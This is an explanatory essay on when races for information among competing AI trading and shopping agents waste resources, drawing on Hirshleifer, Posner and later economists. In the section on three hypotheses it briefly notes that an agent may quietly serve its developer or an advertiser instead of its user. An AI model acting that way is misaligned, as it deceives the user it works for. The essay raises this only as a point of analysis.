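# Wasteful races for information among competing AI agents: how to recognise, measure and curb them

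## What an information race is and when it counts as waste

An information race is a contest in which rivals spend resources to know something sooner or better than one another. Stock traders race for company news, and bargain hunters race for underpriced goods. Economists have argued for more than fifty years that such contests can leave a society poorer even when every contestant behaves sensibly. AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or firm by searching, trading or buying, for example, have begun to take part. To judge whether a particular race is wasteful, we add up its gains and losses to society, as a small invented example shows.

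A company is about to announce good news that will lift its share price from $10.00 to $10.50. Two trading agents, owned by different firms, each spend $40 on faster data and computing to learn the news a moment before the rest of the market. One learns it first and buys 200 shares at the old price from traders who have not yet heard. A moment later everyone has the news, and those 200 shares are worth $100 more than the sellers received for them.

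| | From trading | Spent on being early | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the winning agent | +$100 | −$40 | +$60 |
| Owner of the losing agent | $0 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Traders who sold at the old price | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Everyone together | $0 | −$80 | −$80 |

The trading column adds up to zero, because every dollar the winner made came from somebody else. The spending column is a net loss: the race used up engineers' hours, machines and electricity without giving anyone a product. It didn't change what the company is worth, and the news would have come out anyway.

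Each owner spends $40 for an even chance of making $100 from the trade, an average profit of $10. If neither spent anything and a coin toss decided who got the $100, each would average $50. But if only one owner spends the $40, that owner is certain to win and makes a profit of $60, while the other gets nothing. Each owner does better by spending whatever the other does, so they will race even if both are sensible.

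### Private value and social value

The private value of information is what its holder gains from having it, including gains taken from others. Its social value is what everyone together gains from someone having it, before subtracting the cost of getting it. In the share case, the private value is $100 to whichever agent arrives first, and the social value is zero.

The private and social gains from information can be equal. A fruit grower who learns in the afternoon that frost will come overnight covers the trees and saves $5,000 worth of fruit, which leaves both the grower and society $5,000 better off. A speculator who hears the same forecast and buys fruit contracts before others hear it might also make $5,000, but no extra fruit survives.

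Hirshleifer (1971) set out this distinction in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. The paper argues that people can gain from knowing more than others even when the knowledge is useless to society, because it lets them take a larger share of what already exists. Hirshleifer called this the "distributive aspect" of superior information. The standard view at the time was that markets produce too little new technical knowledge, because inventors can rarely keep others from using it. Hirshleifer accepted that this force exists too, but the two work in opposite directions. The private value of information can therefore be above or below its social value, and the fact that people pay for it doesn't show which.

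Hirshleifer offers a useful test: "Information is of value only if it can affect action." By action Hirshleifer meant what the community as a whole can do differently. Nobody builds, plants or repairs anything differently because an agent heard the company's news a moment early. The share case is an example of what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something everyone will learn anyway. Discovery, by contrast, is knowledge that stays hidden unless someone works to find it.

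### Why a transfer is not waste, and how it causes waste

A transfer moves wealth from one person to another without changing the total, while a real resource cost uses up labour, equipment or energy that could have made something else. In an example from an essay on Econlib, an economics website, someone shattered two friends' car window and took their wallets while they were out kayaking. The stolen cash is a transfer, because the thief can buy as much with it as its owners could have. The broken window is a resource cost, because a glazier must use an hour of labour and a sheet of glass to replace it.

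Calling the stolen cash a transfer does not excuse the theft. A regulator may object to a transfer because it is unfair or because it takes from people who cannot protect themselves, but that is a different complaint from waste. It needs different evidence, and a remedy for one problem may have no effect on the other.

Transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them, as Tollison (2012) explains in *The economic theory of rent seeking*. Tollison credits the idea to a 1967 paper by Gordon Tullock on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used theft to explain what economists had been leaving out of their estimates of the harm from monopoly. The chance to steal draws people into thieving and leads owners to buy protection. Society loses whatever those people and materials could have produced elsewhere, even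 if every stolen object stays in perfect condition. Posner argued that the chance of a monopoly profit likewise draws resources into the effort to become a monopolist.

The prize in such a contest is a rent, a gain that goes to the winner but does not pay for anything produced. If a concert hall sells a ticket for $50 and fans will pay $200 for it, the $150 difference goes to whoever buys first and pays for no part of the concert. Rent dissipation is the share of a rent that the contestants together use up in competing for it. The two trading agents used up $80 competing for $100, so dissipation was 80%.

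Posner assumed, as a simplification, that rivals keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar of expected gain, and that the cost of winning a monopoly is constant. Total spending then equals the entire prize, which in the share case would mean $50 from each agent. Posner assumed this full dissipation and did not observe it, but where it happens, the winners earn only ordinary profits. Earlier researchers had looked for monopoly by looking for unusually high returns, and Posner objected that firms would already have spent those returns on winning the monopoly. A regulator who finds thin margins among fast traders therefore cannot conclude that the race is harmless, because a very wasteful race would also produce thin margins.

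Spending on such contests can be large compared with the losses economists usually count. Posner took an existing estimate that put the output lost to monopoly in American manufacturing at 0.1% of national product, added what firms would spend if they used up the full value of monopoly profits competing for them, and got about 3.4%. He did not trust the figure because the original estimate relied on rates of return, but it still gives an idea of how much loss an estimate can omit when it leaves out this spending.

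One correction runs the other way: the price an agent pays is not always a resource cost. Suppose the $40 buys a data feed that costs the vendor $5 to supply. Then $35 of it is another transfer, this time to the vendor, and the two agents together have used up $10 of real resources instead of $80. Anyone adding up the cost of a race has to ask where the money went. (The vendor's $35 may of course become a prize in its turn, for which other vendors compete.)

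### The people on the other side of the trade

Adverse selection is the loss suffered by someone who trades with a better-informed party. A buyer suffers it by paying full price for a used car that the seller knows has a failing gearbox. The traders who sold 200 shares at $10.00 suffered it too.

People who expect such losses protect themselves, as Posner's householders do against thieves. A dealer who cannot tell which customers have early news might charge all of them $10.05 a share instead of $10.00. An ordinary saver then either pays five cents a share toward the dealer's losses to faster traders or decides not to buy. The five cents is a transfer, but a purchase that no longer happens is a real loss because it would have benefited both sides. The table above does not include that loss.

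### When the spending counts as waste

Let *S* be the social value of the information and *C* the real resources that all contestants together use up. The race leaves society better off if *S* is greater than *C* and worse off if *S* is less than *C*. The private prize determines how much the contestants spend, but it is not a term in this comparison.

In the share case *S* is zero and *C* is $80. If a supplier sees the early price movement, cancels a pointless production run and saves $30, society's loss shrinks to $50. If the saving is $200, society comes out $120 ahead, and a ban on the race would do harm. Even then, some of the spending may be waste. One agent alone would have brought the news to market for $40. If the second agent's $40 did not make the news arrive any sooner, it only affected which agent won. A market designer will usually care more about this avoidable spending than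 about the overall balance, since the realistic alternative to the present race is most often a cheaper way of getting the same information rather than no information.

### What AI agents do now

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, write that developers are working toward agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and negotiate with one another. If better agents win better terms, they ask, will there be an arms race that favours whoever has the most computing power, data and skill? They also note that one-to-one bargaining can raise costs through "deadweight investments in bargaining position". For example, a buyer's agent might pay to learn the lowest price a seller would take for a lamp, while the seller's agent pays to learn the most the buyer would give, though neither payment improves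 the lamp.

AI agents are already used in trading. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts to do this, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account. A use can be a request for data or a trade, so the figure doesn't measure trading volume. Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that these would be available to millions of users.

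Shopping agents search a good deal and buy little. An Accenture executive said they made fewer than 1% of American purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Their orders are spread thinly across many shops; the fraud-prevention firm Accertify found them at 55% of the online retailers in its sample. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents over the same weekend (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). A year earlier, it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much.

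Growth from this low base is fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders on the company's network as in the 2025 peak season. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on the retail platform commercetools quadrupled in a month, by the company's own count. Both companies sell services to online shops and see only their own customers, so the figures are weak evidence about retail as a whole. Searching matters more than buying for information races, because a contestant can use resources without completing a purchase.

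### Three hypotheses about AI

There are three reasons to expect AI agents to make information races larger or more wasteful, but all three are untested guesses.

**Cheaper information can increase waste by attracting more agents.** Robinhood offers its customers' agents "an even greater edge" through subscriptions: weather forecasts for $5 a month, the share dealings of members of Congress for $10, unusual options trades for $30, with satellite images to follow. In the share case, two agents who each spend $40 to be early waste $80. A third would stay out, since a one-in-three chance of $100 is worth only $33. If the cost falls to $10, two agents waste only $20, but there is room for ten with equal chances, and ten would use up the full $100. Depending on the market, data could instead become so cheap that every trader has it, leaving nobody selling at the old price and no prize to win.

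**More contestants enter.** Work that once required a staff of analysts now requires an account and a subscription. A Robinhood executive told customers that "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood". This is a sales line, but it describes the pressure well, since people may join a race mainly to avoid being the slow trader in it. But newcomers may change nothing in a contest that only the two or three fastest firms can win. Measuring the effect of entry therefore requires tracking whether total spending rises as agents enter, as well as counting accounts.

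**Agents pursue one measurable reward very hard.** A human analyst has other duties and limited working hours. An agent trained or instructed to maximise trading profit may go on buying data for as long as each purchase raises expected profit, ignoring other traders' losses. Firms already pay human traders by profit, though, and those traders also ignore what the other side loses. An owner can also deduct the cost of data from the agent's reward. That would stop purchases that cost more than they earn, but it would not have saved the $80, because every dollar was worth spending from the owner's point of view. Stocker and Lehr add that an agent may quietly serve its developer or an advertiser as well as its user, in which case it pursues a different reward from the one the user had in mind. Experiments that give agents different rewards in the same market could separate these explanations.

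### The order of work

The best first step in judging a real race is to estimate the value of the information, because that may settle whether the race is wasteful. If early knowledge lets people produce far more than the contestants spend, there may be little to fix. The next step is to consider side benefits, which can turn an apparent loss into a gain. The most important of these is that better-informed prices guide people who never entered the race.

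If a gap remains between private and social value, we can predict how much rivals will spend from the size of the gap, the number of rivals and the cost of competing, then measure their spending to test the prediction. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is a good place to learn how to do this because exchanges keep such exact records. The next step is to examine the agents themselves. If they overspend because the market rewards it, the market's rules should change, but a new trading rule may miss the cause if the overspending comes from how developers trained them. The choice of remedy depends on all of this, and its effects need checking afterwards because contestants who can no longer gain by being faster may spend the same money on becoming better informed in some other way.

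## Deciding whether information creates value or only moves it

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives several reasons, besides the ease of copying, to fear that markets produce too little new knowledge. Suppose a firm pays for elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal resists great heat. A patent brings in some money from those who use the metal, but a chemist who takes the hint and tests related metals pays nothing. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would make researchers try less hard to succeed. When an inventor charges for knowledge, the price keeps out some people who could have used it at no cost to anyone. Arrow concluded that free enterprise invests too little in research, and that the shortfall is greatest in basic research.

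Hirshleifer built a very small imaginary economy to see how strongly the chance to profit at other people's expense pushes the other way. He calculated how well off people are when nobody has a piece of information, when one person has it, and when everybody has it. The private value of the information is how much one person gains by being the only one to have it, and the social value of telling everyone is how much better or worse off people are overall when everybody has it than when nobody does. The same three calculations work for a real market, though the numbers are harder to get.

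### An economy with only corn

Everyone in this economy is alike and owns only corn. Each person has 100 units today and will harvest 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good year at 0.6. Nobody can store corn or plant more. People can only trade claims to next year's corn. A good-year claim delivers one unit only if the year is good, and a bad-year claim delivers one unit only if it is bad.

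Hirshleifer scores well-being with a utility function, a formula that turns amounts of corn into a measure of satisfaction. He uses the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A person's expected utility is

ln(corn today) + 0.6 × ln(corn in a good year) + 0.4 × ln(corn in a bad year).

With 100, 200 and 80 units this comes to 4.6052 + 0.6 × 5.2983 + 0.4 × 4.3820, or 9.5370.

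The same formula gives the prices of the claims. Because everyone is alike, prices must settle where each person is content to keep what they have. With logarithmic utility, one more unit adds its probability divided by the amount already held to expected utility. One more unit of corn today adds 1/100, or 0.010. One more good-year claim adds 0.6/200, or 0.003, so it trades for 0.3 units of today's corn. One more bad-year claim adds 0.4/80, or 0.005, so it trades for 0.5 units. At these prices, each person's total wealth is 100 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 200 units of today's corn.

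### One person learns the news

Now suppose one person learns for certain, before everyone else, that next year will be good. Bad-year claims are then worthless, but the neighbours don't know that and still pay 0.5 each for them. The informed person sells all 80 for 40 units of corn and spends the corn on 133.3 good-year claims at 0.3 each. Next year this person eats 333.3 units instead of 200.

If the news had been of a bad year, the person would have sold 200 good-year claims for 60 units and bought 120 bad-year claims, ending with 200 units instead of 80. Nobody knows in advance which news will come, so we weight the two results by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. Expected utility rises from 9.5370 to 10.2100.

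Speculation raises expected utility even more, to 10.8830. If the person learns that next year will be good, they put their entire wealth of 200, including the corn meant for today, into good-year claims. At a price of 0.3, this buys 666.7 claims. They then tell everyone, and the price rises to 0.5, making the claims worth 333.3 units of today's corn. Selling half of them leaves 166.7 units to eat today and 333.3 next year. If the news is bad, they buy 400 bad-year claims at 0.5, and the price rises to 1.25 after they tell everyone. Selling half gives them 250 units today and leaves 200 for next year.

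| Who has the information | If the year is good (today, next year) | If the year is bad (today, next year) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who swaps unwanted claims | 100, 333.3 | 100, 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who speculates and then tells everyone | 166.7, 333.3 | 250, 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone, before any trading | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |

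Utility scores mean little on their own, but we can convert them back into units of corn. By the same formula, a person would give up to 57 of the 200 units of wealth for the news alone, and up to 98 for the news and the chance to speculate on it.

The last row of the table gives the social value, which is zero. If everyone hears that the year will be good, the price of a bad-year claim falls to zero and the price of a good-year claim rises to 0.5. But everybody holds the same claims and has heard the same news, so nobody trades, and each person still eats 100 units now and 200 later. Utility is 9.9035 when the news is good and 8.9873 when it is bad. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these average 9.5370, the same as without the announcement. People learned about their harvest earlier, but the harvest did not change, so the community should pay nothing for the announcement.

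The informed person's extra corn therefore came from the neighbours. In a good year, the neighbours go without the 133.3 units they sold and hold 80 tickets that pay nothing.

Two assumptions make the private gains look large: one person's trades are too small to move prices, and the neighbours don't become suspicious when somebody offers to sell every bad-year claim they own. Real dealers do become suspicious and adjust their prices. The zero in the last row needs neither assumption, but it does require that everyone is alike and that nobody can grow anything different.

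### Letting people plant

Hirshleifer next gives each person one productive choice. Anyone can give up 1 unit of corn today to get 2.5 more units next year, but must decide now whether the extra corn will come in a good year or a bad one. This is like choosing between a seed that thrives only in good weather and one that thrives only in bad.

*Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1967), an early draft of the argument, gives the break-even yield for each choice. Good-year seed has to yield more than 3.3 units to be worth planting, because each unit sells for only 0.3 today. Bad-year seed has to yield more than 2. With a yield of 2.5, everyone plants bad-year seed. Each person then has 99 units today and either 200 or 82.5 next year.

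Suppose one person learns privately that the year will be good. The community would be better off if this person planted good-year seed, but the person still earns more by planting bad-year seed. Claims on 2.5 units of bad-year corn sell for 1.25 units today, which buys about 4.2 good-year claims, while planting good-year seed would have produced only 2.5. So the person plants a crop that is certain to fail, sells the claims on it to people who don't know, and ends up with 337.5 units. The person gets rich from the private knowledge, but it doesn't improve anyone's planting, including their own.

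A public announcement does correct it. Once everyone knows that the year will be good, good-year claims trade at 0.5, good-year seed becomes the profitable one, and each person harvests 202.5 units instead of 200. An announcement of a bad year doesn't change the harvest, because everyone has already chosen the right seed. The information now has a social value of 2.5 units per person in good years, or 1.5 on average.

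Hirshleifer stresses how small this is compared with what one person could make by being the only one to know. The lone insider gains 137.5 units in a good year and 120 in a bad one, an average of 130.5. He is right about any single person, but social value is the sum of everybody's gains. If 87 people can replant, the announcement produces as much extra corn as the insider could have taken, and if a thousand can, it produces more than ten times as much. Judging a real case therefore means counting the people who could act on the news as well as looking at how much an insider could gain.

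### How private news reaches other people

All of this social value depends on the news getting out before planting. A speculator who has put everything into good-year claims has a reason to spread the news, because they profit only when the price rises, and it rises when others learn what they know. Investors do the same when they bet against a company's shares and then publish a damaging report on it. Money spent on spreading the news is further waste in the economy without planting, but it can be useful if the news reaches people while they can still choose their seed.

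Hirshleifer assumes that the speculator's information is true and that everyone believes it. In practice, someone with a large position gains from any announcement that moves the price in their favour, even a false one, so the incentive to publicise is useful only to the extent that others can check what is announced.

Selling the information is another way to profit from it, and possibly a better one, since a trader's profit is limited by their own stock of corn. But the seller has to prove that they have the information, because anyone can claim to know next year's weather. Arrow had already pointed out that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. He suggested that they might judge by how much similar information had been worth in the past. An AI agent choosing between data subscriptions is in much the same position,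 because it can check a vendor's record but cannot see tomorrow's data.

Trading can also reveal news, because purchases push up a price that others can see. Grossman and Stiglitz later built their theory around this effect, but Hirshleifer's example rules it out by assuming the trader is too small to move prices.

In the 1967 draft, Hirshleifer thought that people probably put too much effort into finding things out and too little into spreading what they find, and he suggested that governments might do well to subsidise industrial espionage. In the more cautious published article, he holds that people will in general overspend on information when there is no production. With production, the benefits of better decisions have to be set against the costs of finding and spreading information, and "there may or may not be private overinvestment".

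Kurlat (2019) found a way to measure how far information creates value, rather than only moving it, in some financial markets. The measure is what a little more expertise adds to society's wealth, divided by what it adds to the expert's own income. It can be calculated from traders' average profits, the share of bad assets among those traded, and how much trade in good assets grows when more capital comes in. For the underwriting of junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with a high risk of not repaying, the ratio was 0.16. Experts have reason to keep spending on skill until the last dollar earns them just a dollar, and at a ratio of 0.16 that last dollar adds 16 cents to society's wealth.

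Kurlat's *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, an earlier version of the same work, put the ratio at 0.09 to 0.26 for junk bonds and 0.64 to 0.83 for venture capital. Both ranges are below one, so the last dollar spent on expertise loses money for society in both markets, though far less in venture capital. The ratio describes only that last dollar, so experts as a group could still be worth what they cost. The estimates also depend on a model of how informed and uninformed people trade, and they come from markets that AI agents had not yet entered.

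### News that arrives before people have insured

An announcement can also do harm, even when it is free and accurate. Hirshleifer shows this by dropping the assumption that everyone owns the same things. Suppose one farmer owns low ground and another owns a hill. Dry and wet years are equally likely. In a dry year the low farm yields 150 units and the hill farm 50, and in a wet year the yields are reversed. If the farmers trade claims in advance, each can get 100 units whatever the weather.

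Suppose a forecaster announces a dry year before the farmers have traded. The low farmer then has no reason to share, and the two end up with 150 and 50 units. Total output hasn't changed, but each farmer has gone from a certain 100 units to an even chance of 150 or 50. On Hirshleifer's logarithmic scale, that gamble is worth about 87 certain units, so each farmer would have paid up to about 13 units to keep the forecaster quiet until they had traded.

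If they trade before the announcement, it does no damage. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, because trading is continuous and people have usually made their arrangements before any particular piece of news arrives. That seems right for shares, which trade all day, but it is less convincing for contracts renewed once a year, such as home insurance. A household that learns in March that its street will flood in May can move the furniture upstairs, but if insurers have learned it too, the household can no longer buy insurance at an ordinary price.

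*The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model. Public information helps people protect themselves, as the household does by moving its furniture, but it also reduces the insurance they can buy from one another. If that insurance would have done more good than the precautions, the information leaves society worse off. A regulator who wants to end a race for private access by requiring early public disclosure should first check whether people rely on insurance they can buy only while the outcome is unknown.

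### Paying to settle a disagreement

When people disagree about the odds, they can overspend even on information they intend to make public. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race, which has some social value because it identifies the faster horse and so helps breeders. Suppose this information is worth $5 and the race costs $100 to stage. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But if two owners are equally sure, they can split the cost, and each pays $50 and expects to come out $40 ahead. The race then goes ahead, although they can't both be right, and society spends $100 on information worth $5.

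The owners only needed to believe they were right. Firms that each believe their own trading agent forecasts best likewise have a motive to pay for data they expect to prove it, even though some of them must be mistaken.

### Discovery

All the cases so far concern foreknowledge. As an example of discovery, Hirshleifer imagines a search for an alloy with a melting point high enough to make nuclear fusion cheap. This search has a benefit that foreknowledge lacks, because society might otherwise never have the alloy.

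A discoverer can still profit by trading on the discovery before others learn of it. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. Whitney spent years trying to enforce the patent, mostly in vain, and economists have used his story to argue for stronger patents. But because he knew about the machine first, he could also have bought land suited to cotton, or sites along the routes where cotton would be shipped, and waited for prices to rise.

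Hirshleifer separates two effects of such an invention. The technological effect is the real saving from cheaper processing, which makes society richer. The pecuniary effect is the change in the prices of land, cotton and competing goods such as wool, which moves wealth between their owners. An inventor might profit from either, and the size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. For example, a small improvement in locomotives might lead a railway's planners to choose a different route, which would improve transport only slightly but cause enormous changes in land values along the two routes.

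This is why he would not say whether inventors earn too much or too little. An inventor's trading profits might exceed what a patent would earn, or they might fall far short. An inventor may have little money to trade with, and even Whitney could not be sure that the gin would make cotton cheaper, since so much else affects its price. Anyone judging a search for hidden knowledge should therefore estimate the technological effect by itself, because neither the searcher's profit nor the size of the price movement is a substitute for it.

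### Questions to ask about any piece of information

Hirshleifer's cases reduce to four questions:

1. Would it come out anyway, and how much later? If so, only the benefit of having it earlier counts.
2. Could anyone use it to produce more or to avoid a real loss?
3. Would it reach those people in time, and in enough detail to act on?
4. Would it arrive before people have insured against the event?

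We can try them on three things that an AI agent might buy. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe x402, a payment protocol that settles each purchase in a digital currency, as the most widely deployed way that agents are said to pay for data, computing and APIs, which let one program use another's services. The purchases below are possibilities rather than typical cases, because Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis on the blog of the blockchain firm TRM Labs, finds that most of x402's volume does not come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce.

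The first purchase is a monsoon forecast. The forecast can't change whether the rain comes, so it is foreknowledge, but farmers can act on it. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that small farmers in that Indian state saved up to $560 by adapting to AI forecasts. That figure is the largest saving, not the average, but farmers could make it without anyone else losing.

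It is less certain that such a forecast will arrive in time and in enough detail. India's weather service launched an AI monsoon model in May 2026, partly to help with farm planning (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That same month, the service forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, describe the delayed monsoon, erratic June rain and shrinking sowing period for small farmers that followed. They also blame weak local advice and call for field-level forecasting tools. A free, early and public forecast for a whole state may still be too coarse to show a farmer when to plant. An agent that buys a better forecast for a farm is probably creating value, but if a trading firm's agent buys it and keeps it secret, the firm can profit without changing how any farmer plants.

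Suppose an agent pays for a feed that delivers the official estimate of the national harvest at 11:59, when everyone else will have it at noon. The feed has no social value, because the estimate comes out anyway and nobody can replant a field or redirect a ship in one minute. It remains to work out how much of the feed's price covers real resources and how much is a transfer to the vendor. The same estimate a month before planting might be worth a great deal. A rule that sorts purchases by subject, such as one that allows "crop data" and bans "market data", would treat the two purchases the same even though their social value may differ greatly.

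The third purchase is computing time to search for a heat-resistant alloy. If nobody else is looking, this is discovery in the full sense, and the agent deserves credit for everything the alloy makes possible. But suppose five firms have set agents on the same search, and the winner finds the alloy three days before the next firm would have. If the alloy saves society $1 million a day, the winner has added $3 million of value. The patent might be worth $500 million, and all five firms will base their spending on computing on that figure.

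## Crediting the benefits of better-informed prices

Hirshleifer's corn economy leaves out one way for private news to spread. In most real markets, enough buying pushes up a price that everyone can see. If the speculator who heard a frost forecast and bought fruit contracts raises their price during the afternoon, a grower who never paid for a forecast can see that somebody expects a shortage. The grower can then cover the trees before nightfall, so the speculator's data ends up saving fruit.

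Citrus futures provide some evidence of this. In a 1984 study, the economist Richard Roll found that their prices reflected traders' private knowledge of the weather and improved even on public forecasts (cited in Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2007, an early version of *Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment*).

The best case for private information gathering is its side benefit of better-informed prices. Many people each know a little about a company or a crop, far too many for its manager to consult. They trade on what they know in the hope of profit, and the manager, a lender or a rival can then use the price as a free summary of their combined knowledge. Friedrich Hayek made this argument about prices in general in 1945. If it holds for a particular market, some of the spending that looks like a fight over a fixed prize also pays for a public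 benefit.

### Why informed traders need some reward

Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information if it costs money to obtain. Suppose a share trades at $10 and will turn out to be worth either $12 or $8, with equal chances. A trader can pay $50 to find out which, and can buy or sell 100 shares. If the price stays at $10, the trader makes $200, or $150 after paying for the research. If the price had already moved to the true value, the trader would lose the $50, so nobody would do the research. But if nobody does it, the price stays at $10 and research becomes profitable again.

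The lasting outcome is somewhere in between. Traders keep doing research until the price has moved, on average, $1.50 of the $2 towards the true value. The remaining 50 cents on each of 100 shares just covers the $50. This works only if everyone else is kept from working out the true value by watching the price. In these models, they can't work it out because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as paying a tax bill, and an observer who sees the price rise can't tell how much of the rise came from those people's orders.

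A rule that removed all profit from informed trading would therefore also end the research, and the price would stop being a useful guide. It follows that traders need some reward, but not that their present reward is the right size or that anyone uses the better price. In the example, people who trade to pay their tax bills fund the research through their losses, and competition among researchers turns all of that money into costs, much as in Posner's account of monopoly. Whether this spending is wasteful depends on what other people do with the price.

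### How share prices guide investment

In the published version of their paper, Dow, Goldstein and Guembel (2017) model a company whose manager learns from its share price. The manager can carry on as before or start a new project, which is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Traders can pay to study the project. A dealer sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at the company's expected value given that total. The manager sees the price before deciding whether to start the project.

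But the share's value depends on the project only if the manager goes ahead with it. A trader who buys shares after discovering that a project is excellent gains nothing if the manager cancels it. The table shows how much this matters for a company worth $1.02 a share if it carries on as before. The first two rows use payoffs from the paper, and the third adds a much safer project with the same $2 spread between success and failure.

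| Share value if the project goes well or badly | Manager's choice without further news | Gain per share to a lone trader who learns the outcome | Gain per share to the company if the manager learns it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 or $0.00 | Cancel | $0.00 | $0.49 |
| $2.04 or $0.04 | Go ahead | $1.00 | $0.49 |
| $3.00 or $1.00 | Go ahead | $1.00 | $0.01 |

In the first row, the project is worth $1.00 on average, less than the $1.02 from carrying on without it, so the manager cancels it. A lone trader's orders are too small to change that decision, so research earns nothing. If the manager knew the outcome, the company would be worth $2.00 half the time and $1.02 the other half, an average of $1.51, or 49 cents more. Adding 4 cents to both payoffs raises the project's average to $1.04, so the manager goes ahead and the shares trade at that price. A trader who knows the outcome then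 makes $1.00 by buying before good news or selling before bad. The knowledge is still worth 49 cents to the company. In the third row it is worth only a cent, because failure would leave the company just 2 cents worse off than cancelling, but the trader still makes $1.00.

Traders' incentives to do research don't match its value to society. In the full model, information is most valuable when the project is borderline, and its value falls as the choice becomes more obvious in either direction. Yet traders keep doing more research as the project's prospects improve. Dow and colleagues link this to Hirshleifer's distinction between discovery and foreknowledge. Studying a doubtful project is discovery, because if the manager cancels it, nobody will ever find out whether it would have worked, while studying a project that is sure to go ahead is foreknowledge.

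In the 2007 version, Dow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a company's existing assets. A factory that already runs will go on affecting the share price whatever traders find out about it. A proposed factory may never be built, so traders have less reason to study it, other things being equal. A firm that rewards its trading agent by profit should expect the agent to favour existing assets in its research too. Dow and colleagues also conclude that shareholders can gain from a manager who is known to invest a little too readily. Such a manager cancels fewer projects, so more traders study them, and the better-informed price helps prevent some of the worst mistakes.

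Research into doubtful projects can also stop suddenly. Studying such a project is profitable for one trader only if many others study it too, because only a strong rise in the price will persuade the manager to go ahead. The market can therefore settle with a lot of research or with none, and slightly worse prospects can tip it from one state to the other. In a numerical example by Dow and colleagues, the value of new projects falls by 2.9%. If traders keep studying them as before, productivity across the economy drops by 1.3%, but if they stop, it drops by 11.6%. The numbers were chosen to be close to the tipping point, so the example shows that the effect can be large, not that it usually is. Dow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a company would already have taken up any clearly good project, leaving mostly borderline ones.

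### Putting a number on the benefit

Dow and colleagues judge the outcome by the expected value of the company minus the cost of the research, leaving out trading profits because they are transfers. A regulator can make the same calculation for a real market by finding a decision that somebody makes after looking at the price, then estimating how much a better decision would be worth and how often the price would lead to it in time.

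Suppose the company in the first row of the table has a million shares. Knowing the outcome would add $490,000 to its value on average. If traders' research reveals the outcome through the price half the time, and otherwise leaves the decision unchanged, the benefit is $245,000. If traders spend $100,000 on research in total, society gains $145,000, regardless of who won the trades. But if the manager made the decision before the price moved, the benefit is zero and society loses $100,000.

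Such calculations are rare. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, led to calls for regulators to weigh costs against benefits. According to *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Financial Regulation*, these calls revealed a "paucity of work on allocative efficiency in financial markets". Researchers more often measure price informativeness, or how much an observer can learn about an asset's true worth from its price. By Hirshleifer's test, a more informative price brings a benefit only if somebody acts on it.

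### When traders collect too much information, and when too little

Traders learn from prices too, and this can push their spending on information either way. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, model a market in which each trader first pays for a private signal about an asset's worth. Paying more buys a more accurate signal. Each trader then submits a schedule that states how much to buy at every possible price, as bidders do in Treasury auctions. The schedule takes the form

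*x = a × s + b − c × p*,

where *x* is the quantity, *s* the trader's signal and *p* the price. The number *a* is how strongly the trader responds to the signal, *c* is how much the order shrinks as the price rises, and *b* is a constant.

Traders choose *a* for their own profit and ignore two effects on everyone else. One is a learning effect. When all traders respond more strongly to their signals, the price reflects more of what they know, and others can use that information. Traders earn nothing for sharing it, so ignoring this effect leads them to respond too weakly.

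The other effect comes from errors in the signals. Suppose faulty data leads some traders to overvalue a bond. Their orders push up its price, people who valued it correctly buy less, and some of the bonds end up with the wrong owners. The higher price only transfers money from buyers to sellers, but the misplaced bonds are a real loss because, in the model, taking on a larger position becomes more and more costly for a trader. Traders ignore the harm their errors do to others in this way, so they respond too strongly to their signals. Pavan and colleagues call this a pecuniary externality; "noise effect" is a plainer name.

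Traders choose a response of 1/(λΛ), while the efficient response is 1/(λ(Λ − L + N)). Here λ is the cost of trading, Λ is a number above 1 that grows as private signals become less useful, and L and N are the sizes of the learning and noise effects. If N is bigger than L, traders respond more strongly than is efficient.

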